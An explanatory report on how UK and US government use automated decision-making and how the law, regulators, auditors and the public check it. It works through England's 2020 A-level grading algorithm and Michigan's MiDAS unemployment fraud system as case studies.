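# Oversight of automated decision-making in UK and US government

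## Automated decisions in government and the checks on them

Government bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which visa applications get closer scrutiny and where police officers patrol. An automated decision-making system is software that makes or influences an official decision about a person. The term covers both a formula that calculates a pension and a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a claimant is to be lying. The Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make British benefit decisions if an official was responsible for its operation.

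### One claim, decided in different ways

Suppose a woman called Dana applies for help with her rent. She earns £1,100 a month, has moved twice in a year and opened a new bank account last month.

A system of fixed rules checks a claim against a scheme's conditions, which a programmer has turned into code. One rule might be that a tenant who earns less than £1,400 a month qualifies. Anyone who can read the rule can check the result, but a mistake in the rule affects every claimant in the same position.

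A learned risk score is based on patterns in past cases rather than a rule someone wrote. Developers give the software thousands of past claims, each marked to show whether investigators found fraud, and the software finds what the fraudulent claims had in common. It then gives Dana's claim a score of 0.82 out of 1, perhaps because recent moves and new bank accounts were common among those claims. The score depends on whom officials chose to investigate in the past. If they looked harder at one group, the records contain more proven fraud from that group, and the software will tend to score its members higher.

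How a public body uses an output is separate from whether the software produced it with rules or a learned score. In decision support, an official sees the score on a screen, rings Dana, reads her tenancy agreement and decides whether to pay. In a fully automated decision, the system suspends the payment and sends a letter whenever the score is above 0.8, and no official looks at the file. Either kind of software can be used in either way, so even a simple checklist can cut off a claim without human involvement. Under UK data protection law, what matters is how the output is used, not how sophisticated the software is. *What is ADM?*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that a system can fall under the rules on automated decisions without using any artificial intelligence.

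### False positives

A false positive is a case that a system flags wrongly, such as an honest claim marked as likely fraud. Even a fairly accurate system produces many false positives when it searches for something rare. If 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones will catch 900 frauds and miss 100. It will also flag 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims, so about 85% of the 5,850 flagged claims will be honest.

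If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If 10% of claims were fraudulent instead of 1%, about two-thirds of the claims flagged by the same model would be fraudulent. With fraud at 1%, *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flagged claims to be fraudulent. A department can therefore truthfully report that its model catches 90% of fraud while most of the people it flags are honest. How much that matters depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. A phone call would take Dana a few minutes, but she might lose her flat if her payment were suspended.

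Poor data also causes errors. HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, tried to find people who had left the country and were still claiming child benefit. In February 2026, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, that in 63% of those cases the people had not left permanently. She said some might have come home across the Irish land border and others might never have taken their flight (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

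### Four checks

Public awareness, government review, advisory bodies and the terms of industry partnerships can each catch such errors, but they differ greatly in what they can make a public body do.

Public awareness means that people outside government know that a system exists and roughly what it does. It has no legal power to stop or delay anything. It works through embarrassment, votes and lawsuits, and a determined minister can endure the embarrassment. People can force some disclosure through freedom of information laws in both countries, subject to exemptions for such things as law enforcement and commercial secrets. Both governments also publish lists of systems, the UK through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the US through federal AI use case inventories. The other checks often begin with public awareness, because a claimant who does not know that software flagged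 her has no reason to challenge the software. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often do not know when AI affects them and their rights.

Government bodies have the strongest powers to review automated decisions. Departments write impact assessments of their own systems, and auditors, regulators, legislatures and courts provide further review. A court can quash a decision or forbid a practice. The UK data protection regulator can order a public body to hand over information or to stop using personal data in certain ways. Auditors can obtain papers and publish what they find, but the department decides whether to act on their advice. A department's own assessment can delay a launch if senior officials take it seriously, but the public may never see it.

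Advisory bodies are ethics committees, expert panels and task forces that an agency or legislature sets up to comment on automated systems. Most can only advise. They may delay a project if the agency has promised to wait for their opinion, but the agency can usually overrule them. Unless the law gives them a right to documents, they see only what the agency chooses to show them.

Oversight of suppliers, the private companies that build, run or license systems for public bodies, depends mostly on the contract. Suppliers often know far more about the software than the officials who use it. A good contract lets the public body inspect, test and suspend the system and end the arrangement, while a bad one obliges it to keep the supplier's methods secret. The rights in either contract belong to the parties, so someone in Dana's position normally cannot enforce them. Buying a system also does not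 transfer legal responsibility to the supplier. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that UK rules on automated decisions bind whoever uses the output to decide about a person, regardless of who built the tool. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought this arrangement was partly at fault, because it lets powerful developers pass liability to deployers who are less able to spot the risks.

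### The law in the UK

A person who objects to an official decision can ask for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the public body acted lawfully, not whether the decision was right. Fairness usually requires that people know the gist of the case against them and have a chance to answer it. Officials must also use the discretion Parliament gives them, so a caseworker who suspends every claim with a high score, without considering the claimant's circumstances, risks a legal challenge. Judges can also intervene when a result is irrational. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for four single mothers whose Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people, fluctuated sharply because the system counted two monthly wages in one assessment period when payday fell near a weekend. The software was following the regulations as written, but the court found it irrational of the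 minister not to correct the problem.

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It governs how a body reaches a decision and does not guarantee a particular outcome. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The court understood why a company might want to do this, but held that it did not release the police from the duty, which was theirs alone.

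Data protection law has the most specific rules, and they changed on 5 February 2026. Until then Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, largely prohibited decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that no human had meaningfully taken part in. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* lists the narrow exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract, decisions that the law authorised, and decisions to which the person had explicitly consented. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, headed *Automated decision-making*, replaced that article with four new ones:

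- Article 22A defines the terms. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.
- Article 22B keeps tight limits on solely automated decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A public body will mostly need to show that the law requires or authorises the decision and, as Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) notes, that a substantial public interest condition applies.
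- Article 22C sets out the safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated, including those that Article 22B restricts.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on such matters as what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

The regulator describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). A department may now use software alone to suspend Dana's rent support, provided it does not rely on special category data and has a lawful basis for using her information. It must tell her about the decision, let her give her side, give her access to a human who can intervene, and let her contest the outcome. A general privacy notice is not enough to meet the duty to tell her. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) reports that, under the regulator's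 draft guidance, people must be told which aspects of their own case influenced the result. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* points out that the new articles do not apply to decisions made before 5 February.

Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Act had "decimated people's protections", according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The loss of protection is probably smaller for benefits than for other fields, since the 1998 Act already supplied the legal authority that the old exception required. The burden has shifted most where public bodies had no such statute. Those bodies used to need a reason to automate a significant decision, but now the person affected has to notice it and object.

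Which rules apply therefore depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils by LOTI and Shoosmiths, explains that human review determines whether a decision is solely automated and is also something that data protection law requires organisations to provide. If an official takes a real part before the decision takes effect, Articles 22B and 22C do not apply, though general data protection law, the equality duty and judicial review still do. The regulator's draft, in Arnold & Porter's summary, calls for active review before the decision takes effect and rules out a token sign-off. The Act also requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. An official who reads Dana's file and has the authority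 to ignore the score would presumably qualify, but one who approves two hundred suspensions in a morning would not, though the department might still believe that a human was in charge. When the regulator studied recruitment, it found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions and that several did not realise or acknowledge it. Experiments on human review have tested whether officials who do read the file notice a system's errors.

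The Data Protection Act 2018 has parallel provisions for police and other law enforcement bodies, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The test of human involvement is the same, but the provisions cover only decisions with an adverse effect.

More detailed rules are being developed slowly. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 (SI 2026/425) require the Information Commissioner to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The code will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant, and the regulator will have to consider it in enforcement. Burges Salmon expected the code in 2026, but by August Arnold & Porter did not expect it to take effect until 2027. The guidance meant to inform the code is also unfinished. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published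 a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, closed its consultation on 29 May and indicated that a final version would follow in the summer. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that the Information Commission had taken over from the ICO on 30 September, with the same role and powers.

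### The law in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions and no equivalent of the UK GDPR. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty system relies mainly on the Constitution and administrative law, both of which long predate such systems.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as a protected interest and required a hearing before a state cut them off. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the requirement more flexible. Judges now weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. A high rate of false positives increases the risk of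 a wrong decision. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho found that the state's formula for setting the care budgets of disabled adults violated due process, because its unreliable data and methods produced arbitrary results.

Administrative law also requires agencies to follow set procedures and act rationally. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can set aside federal action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and agencies must normally give notice and invite comment before they adopt a binding rule. States have similar laws. Changing software can amount to changing a rule, and in 2018 an Arkansas court barred the state from using an algorithm to allocate hours of home care because officials had not given the public proper notice. A few narrower statutes add protections, such as the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which generally stops agencies from cutting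 a federal benefit based on a database match until someone has independently verified the information and the claimant has been notified. The main rules specifically for federal agencies' use of AI are White House memoranda, which a later administration can rewrite.

Several American bodies can investigate automated decisions in government. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, and inspectors general audit programmes within their own agencies and can subpoena documents. Both can recommend changes, but neither can order an agency to switch a system off. Congressional committees can summon witnesses and cut funding, and state auditors and legislatures oversee the many programmes that states run. Usually only a court can order an agency to stop using a system, so someone harmed by it has to find a lawyer first.

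### Who can investigate in the UK, and what regulators told Parliament

British investigators include the Information Commission, the EHRC, the National Audit Office, ombudsmen and parliamentary select committees. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of them devoted to it. The Information Commission oversees the use of personal data across the economy. The EHRC can assess whether a public body has met the equality duty and can issue a compliance notice, which a court can enforce.

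The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. It heard academics and campaigners that autumn and questioned the EHRC, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom on 4 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked whether any of the three regulators could approve or reject an AI product before its release, and none could. William Malcolm of the ICO said that organisations must consult his office about some high-risk uses of data, but that it had "no veto as such".

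Funding came up more than powers did. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its statutory functions, and that this amounted to a 35% cut. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but she said it had not done so with the EHRC. She said healthcare was well regulated but social security, where the child benefit errors arose, was less so. Malcolm thought the ICO's powers were sufficient, and the new Act was about to extend them. Most of its remaining data protection provisions came into force the next day, when the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) listed new powers to compel witnesses to attend interviews and to request technical reports. He accepted, however, that his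 remit covers only personal data and that how to regulate the underlying AI models was still an open question. The ICO also has to use its powers, and in June 2026 critics threatened it with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints, as Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, three weeks after it questioned the regulators. Asked who could block a dangerous system, he pointed to the conditions on automated decisions in the 2025 Act and said that in most other areas regulators judge compliance after release. He had not seen a single review of where the gaps in AI regulation lay. *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) from that session records him saying that each department is responsible for the ethics of its own systems, with shared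 standards from the Government Digital Service. He could not say what power the service had to enforce those standards.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 and went further than the regulators, which had mostly asked for funds and closer cooperation. The MPs and peers called the law itself "patchy and confused" and recommended an AI Bill and a single statutory regulator. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. More money would not have met the committee's main objection, because even a well-funded regulator without a power of prior approval can act only after a system is in use. On automated decisions, the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for stronger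 UK GDPR rules and rejects the idea that simply having a "human in the loop" is enough. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners posted Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

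## England's 2020 exam grades: withdrawn after public protest

In August 2020 the authorities in England abandoned an automated grading system four days after pupils received its results. Ministers had cancelled that summer's exams, including the A-levels that most university applicants take at 18, because of the coronavirus pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, replaced them with grades based on teachers' judgements and a statistical model. No outside body had to approve the model, and the experts and MPs who raised concerns beforehand could only advise.

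Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that its first recommendation was socially distanced exams, followed by delayed exams, with a certificate from teachers as a last resort. The education secretary instead chose calculated grades "without further consultation with Ofqual", according to a statement by Taylor that an MP read out in the House of Commons' *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020). A ministerial direction of 3 April required Ofqual to keep overall results similar, as far as possible, to those of earlier years.

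### How the model turned rankings into grades

For each pupil in each subject, schools submitted the grade the pupil would most likely have achieved and the pupil's rank among the school's entrants. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the technical report published on results day, explains why the regulator did not simply use the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day, but every year some pupils have a bad day. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because research suggests that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades.

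For most pupils, therefore, the model kept the teachers' rankings and ignored their grades. It worked out what share of a school's entrants should get each grade in a subject, then gave out those grades in rank order. The formula for the shares was:

*P*ₖⱼ = *c*ₖⱼ + *r*ⱼ(*q*ₖⱼ − *p*ₖⱼ)

- *P*ₖⱼ is the predicted share of pupils at school *j* who get grade *k* or higher in 2020.
- *c*ₖⱼ is the share who got grade *k* or higher at that school in recent years, which for A-levels usually meant the last three.
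- *q*ₖⱼ is the share of the 2020 class who would get grade *k* or higher if they did as well as pupils nationally with similar results in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.
- *p*ₖⱼ is the same national prediction for the school's earlier pupils.
- *r*ⱼ is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, either in the 2020 class or among the earlier pupils, whichever is lower.

The part in brackets shows whether the 2020 class is stronger or weaker than earlier classes, and *r* reduces that adjustment when records are missing.

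Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for biology in 2020 and entered 60 over the previous three years. None of the 60 got an A* and three got an A. Amina, who has outstanding GCSEs, ranks first in the 2020 class, and her teachers give her an A*. GCSE records exist for 18 of the 20 pupils and for a higher proportion of the earlier 60, so *r* is 0.9.

| Grade or higher | Past results (*c*) | Prediction for past pupils (*p*) | Prediction for 2020 class (*q*) | Model's share (*P*) | Pupils out of 20 |
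|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 5% | 10% | 12% | 6.8% | 1 |
| B | 25% | 30% | 34% | 28.6% | 6 |
| C | 60% | 62% | 65% | 62.7% | 13 |

In the top row, 0 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) gives 1.8%, or about a third of one pupil, so nobody gets an A*. Amina gets the only A. The pupil ranked second gets a B, even if the teachers thought the two were almost equally good. (In a last step, exam boards set national grade boundaries that could move pupils close to a boundary. The example assumes that nobody here moved.)

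Amina's own GCSEs hardly help her. In the sample figures that Ofqual published, a pupil in the top tenth nationally had a 36% chance of an A*, which adds only two percentage points to *q* when spread over 18 pupils. At a school where 10% of earlier pupils had got an A*, the same adjustment would produce a share of 11.8%, enough for two A*s. Ofqual had considered predicting pupils' grades from their own records, but rejected this partly because it might be "akin to profiling", and chose a method that made Amina's grade depend heavily on the records of earlier pupils at her school.

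### The exception for small classes

A school's past results say little about a class of three, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size with a harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the smaller of two numbers:

*H* = 1 / (0.5/*n* + 0.5/*m*)

Here *n* is the number of entrants in 2020 and *m* is the total in the earlier years. If *H* was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone determined the grades. From 5 to 15, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − *H*)/10. Amina's class has an *H* of 30, so the model alone determines her grade. In a class of three with nine earlier pupils, *H* would be 4.5 and she would keep her A\*.

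Ofqual knew this would favour pupils in small classes, because teachers' grades tended to be generous. It considered lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to the pupils in them. Pupils in larger classes could still lose out, because they competed with pupils in small classes for university places.

The benefit was uneven. About 72% of the schools and colleges that entered pupils for Latin had classes small enough to use the teachers' grades, compared with 8% for psychology. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2 points at comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual pointed out that such changes also vary by school type in a normal year, but the small-class rule probably explains much of the difference, since private schools tend to have smaller classes.

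### The checks before results day

Ofqual consulted the public in the spring, took advice from a technical group, analysed the effects on different groups of pupils and tested the model on earlier results, but each of these checks left out something that mattered in August.

The public never saw the final model. Tes' *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020) reports minutes showing that Ofqual decided to consult exam boards on it, but not the public. According to FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*, Taylor later told MPs that Ofqual had held back the details because they might have influenced the grades that teachers submitted and because pupils might have worked out their results early. The first reason stopped applying in June, once schools had submitted their grades.

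The model's apparent accuracy depended on the measure used. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 data, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. However, a prediction one grade too low could still lose an applicant a university place. Tes later reported a complaint from the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual had not told it the model's predictive accuracy was only 60% across all subjects. Ofqual argued that exam marking has similar margins of error, but its comparison assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly.

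For its equality analysis, Ofqual checked whether the model's errors on the 2019 data varied with a school's intake, such as its share of poorer pupils. The errors varied very little. However, the analysis used averages, so it could not show what would happen to an exceptional pupil at a school with poor results.

The dispute over advisers began in April, when the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, warned Ofqual about the difficulties ahead and offered help. In a letter written after results day, the society said that too few members of the technical group were independent of government and the qualification regulators. It had proposed two of its fellows, but Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. The society believed that this would stop them from commenting on the chosen model for years, and Civil Service World's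 *A-Level row* put the period at five. Taylor replied that the agreement "does not preclude anyone from commenting on the model" and covered only confidential information shared within the group, as Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms* reports. Even on his reading, the fellows would have struggled to explain publicly any criticism that drew on that information. They did not join the group, so Ofqual went without their independent scrutiny of the model before it was used.

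MPs on the Education Committee also raised concerns in *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020), published on 11 July, a month before the results. Schools Week reported that the committee asked Ofqual to publish the model "immediately to allow time for scrutiny" and to explain how it would treat schools with small or changing classes. It also reported that the committee's Conservative chair, Robert Halfon, feared that the model would discriminate against disadvantaged pupils and that appeals would favour "the well-heeled and sharp-elbowed". Ofqual did not publish the model until results day. In Hansard's *Education* (2020), the Labour peer Lord Watson said that Cambridge Assessment, an exams organisation, had also given a warning two weeks before the results, but that "no action was taken".

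### From results day to withdrawal

Scotland issued calculated grades on 4 August and withdrew them a week later. The government in England then announced a "triple lock", which would let pupils keep their calculated grade, use a mock exam result if it was higher, or sit an exam in the autumn.

A-level results came out in England on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. It lowered about 281,000 grades in total, about 25,000 of them by two grades or more. Overall results were still better than in 2019, with the share at A or above up by 2.4 percentage points, but pupils compared their results with what their teachers had expected.

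A photograph in Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row* shows students marching from Downing Street to the Department for Education. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual and the government gave way. Pupils would receive the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned the following week.

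### Ofqual's defence and the later inquiries

Ofqual argued that it had done what ministers asked and that using teachers' grades instead would also have been unfair. Those grades would have put 37.7% of A-level entries at A or above, up from 25.2% in 2019. Ofqual said this would devalue the grades of earlier pupils who had sat exams, and would reward schools that had been generous while penalising those that had tried to be realistic. Both objections applied to the grades that pupils eventually received.

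Ofqual compared the 2020 results with those of the previous two years by sex, ethnicity, poverty and other characteristics, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Among pupils eligible for free school meals, a common measure of poverty, 18.0% of entries received an A or above, almost the same as in 2019. For other pupils the figure rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. The gap was 7.1 percentage points, slightly wider than the 6.1 points of 2019 and the 6.7 of 2018, although the poorer pupils' GCSE results had also slipped a little. It is reasonable to conclude that the model did not make existing gaps much worse. But many protesters were complaining that a school's history should not limit what a pupil could achieve.

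The Education Committee questioned Ofqual on 2 September. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official statistics, also reviewed the models used in all four UK nations, although it had said that summer that regulating public bodies' operational use of models was not its role (OSR, 2020). *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (OSR, 2021) found that the teams had acted with integrity in a very difficult task, but criticised the limited outside challenge to their methods and the lack of open discussion of the models' limits. Hardly anyone had reviewed individual results before their release, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with mistakes. The review said that anger over grades far from a teacher's prediction was foreseeable and that quality checks should have covered such cases. A person checking Amina's result could have questioned the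 A, given that she was the best biologist her school had taught in years.

By the time the review appeared, the education secretary had already promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms" in 2021.

### Why protest worked

Statisticians and MPs had identified the main risks months earlier, with little effect. In August, however, hundreds of thousands of people saw the model's results for themselves on the same morning. Each pupil could compare the official grade with the teacher's grade and spot a reduction without understanding the formula. Pupils already knew one another from school, and their university places depended on a quick answer. Ministers could also use the teachers' grades as a replacement, because schools had submitted them in June.

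The four UK nations used different models and all withdrew them, which suggests that these conditions mattered more than the details of England's formula. But the four cases were not independent, because once Scotland had withdrawn its model, the other governments found it harder to keep theirs.

People affected by software in the benefits system rarely have these advantages. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that only 18% of people in the UK were aware of the use of AI for welfare benefits, while 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing. The figures come from a survey of 3,513 people for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains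 that the research organisation NatCen carried out the survey in November 2024 with a panel recruited by random sampling, so the results should be a fair guide to the adult population. They do not show how many benefit claimants know about such systems.

A government tracking survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that nearly everyone online had heard of AI, so the low figure does not reflect a general ignorance of it. People seem to know about the uses they see in the news, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) notes that assessing eligibility for benefits gets less public attention than police facial recognition.

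Many people are wary of government AI even if they cannot name an example. In a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% in 2023.

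It is much harder to organise a protest around general unease than around disappointing grades. A benefits fraud model, for instance, flags claimants individually, and a claimant whose payment is late has nothing like a teacher's grade to show her that something went wrong. She could learn from a public register that such a system exists, but she would still have to find out that it had flagged her.

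## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the false accusations it made

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud, usually without an official deciding they were guilty. Many learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The state later reversed about 70% of the findings it reviewed.

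American states run unemployment insurance under federal rules and pay a weekly benefit to people who have lost their jobs. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). FAST Enterprises supplied and configured the software, and a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, advised the agency and managed the project. MiDAS followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and had no learned risk score.

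### From a mismatch to a debt

Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants. A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, for instance because the worker had resigned, or when MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages employers had reported, looking back as far as six years.

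The agency paid benefits by the week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. MiDAS therefore divided a quarter's wages by 13 and treated the result as the claimant's earnings for every week, a practice known as income spreading.

Ray, an invented claimant, is out of work for the first five weeks of the year and receives $300 a week. He starts a job in week six and earns $975 a week for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter, or $7,800 in all. That averages $600 a week over the quarter's 13 weeks.

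| Weeks | Benefit per week | Actual wages per week | Wages MiDAS assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $300 | $0 | $600 |
| 6 to 13 | $0 | $975 | $600 |

Someone earning $600 a week would have been entitled to nothing, so MiDAS now shows an overpayment of $1,500. Ray reported his situation correctly every week, and the error comes entirely from the division.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. Judge Alice Batchelder examined it in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a later decision in the same lawsuit by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states. The form did not use the word "fraud". Its first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored a "No". The outcome depended on the second question, which asked why the claimant believed he was entitled to benefits and offered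 eight answers.

If Ray ticked "I needed the money" or an answer that blamed someone else for filing or certifying his claim, MiDAS recorded fraud. Four other answers described misunderstandings and led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. No answer let him explain that he had been unemployed at the time and so was entitled to the money.

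Failing to answer also counted as fraud. Claimants had 10 days to reply, or 14 if they dealt with the agency on paper. Federal investigators later found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from missed replies. Fraud requires intent to deceive, which MiDAS had no way of assessing.

The penalty was four times any overpayment of $500 or more, and twice any smaller one. Ray would owe $1,500 in repayment and $6,000 in penalties. Interest ran at 1% a month, compounded daily, so after a year the debt would be about $8,460. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once directed the agency, testified that no other state had a penalty that high and that most charged 10% to 15%. At those rates, Ray's penalty would have been between $150 and $225.

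If he did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent him a demand for the money and then arranged to intercept his state and federal tax refunds. The agency could also take part of his wages.

The agency appears to have used the same calculation on Khadija Cole, one of the claimants who sued. It decided that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014, and Lawson considered the identical figures evidence of income spreading. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay another $18,824 in penalties. Cole said she heard nothing about it until a statement of debt arrived in the post around the summer of 2016.

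### How many findings were wrong

The first figures on how many accusations were upheld came from the agency's own staff. In August 2015 the agency withdrew 8,500 disputed cases from the judges due to hear them and asked staff to re-examine them. FOX 17 (2015), a Michigan television station, reported that staff had upheld 582 of the first 7,328 as fraud, or about 8%.

In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had checked a larger set of findings and found 93% of them wrong. The review covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017).

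The most complete count is in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency. Staff had reviewed 62,784 cases in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also worked on. These reversals total about 44,000, the same figure as in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The 85% is a better guide than the earlier 93% because it covers nearly twice as many automated cases.

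Cases involving staff had a lower error rate, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the staff. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and staff who made fraud findings applied the same logic trees. Even with staff involved, the 44% reversal rate was high.

The state's defence was that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), complicates this. It covers cases with some staff involvement, and 72% of the reversals involved income spreading. By then the US Department of Labor had said that the practice could not be used to show that someone had worked in a particular week. The agency reversed such findings unless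 the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers were often reluctant to do. It concluded that there had been no overpayment at all in only 5% of reversals.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to every dollar. Some people had probably made mistakes, and a few may have cheated. In many cases the state did not know whether the claimant had cheated, yet it had imposed a penalty for deliberate deception.

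Besides income spreading, problems moving data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe may have contributed to the false accusations. Government Technology reported that judges' decisions and internal records pointed to these problems, and that officials refused to explain how the accusations had happened.

### The purchase of the system

The agency asked for automatic fraud findings when it bought the software, an early point at which it could have questioned them. The tender, which CSG helped to write, required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue decisions when people did not return their questionnaires. Lawson quoted these terms in 2021, when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* on whether the suppliers should face trial.

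CSG recommended spreading earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants. But it advised the agency to state on the questionnaire that the inquiry concerned fraud and how much money was at stake, and suggested that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. The agency adopted income spreading but rejected the clearer questionnaire and the examiner's review.

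The agency's lawyers did not stop the project either. The questionnaire went through the legal department and then to Geskey, who headed the policy unit. He testified that he had unsuccessfully recommended against the logic trees for fraud, and that he had not personally checked whether certain forms were legally sufficient. The official whose team drafted the forms could not recall whether anyone had discussed due process.

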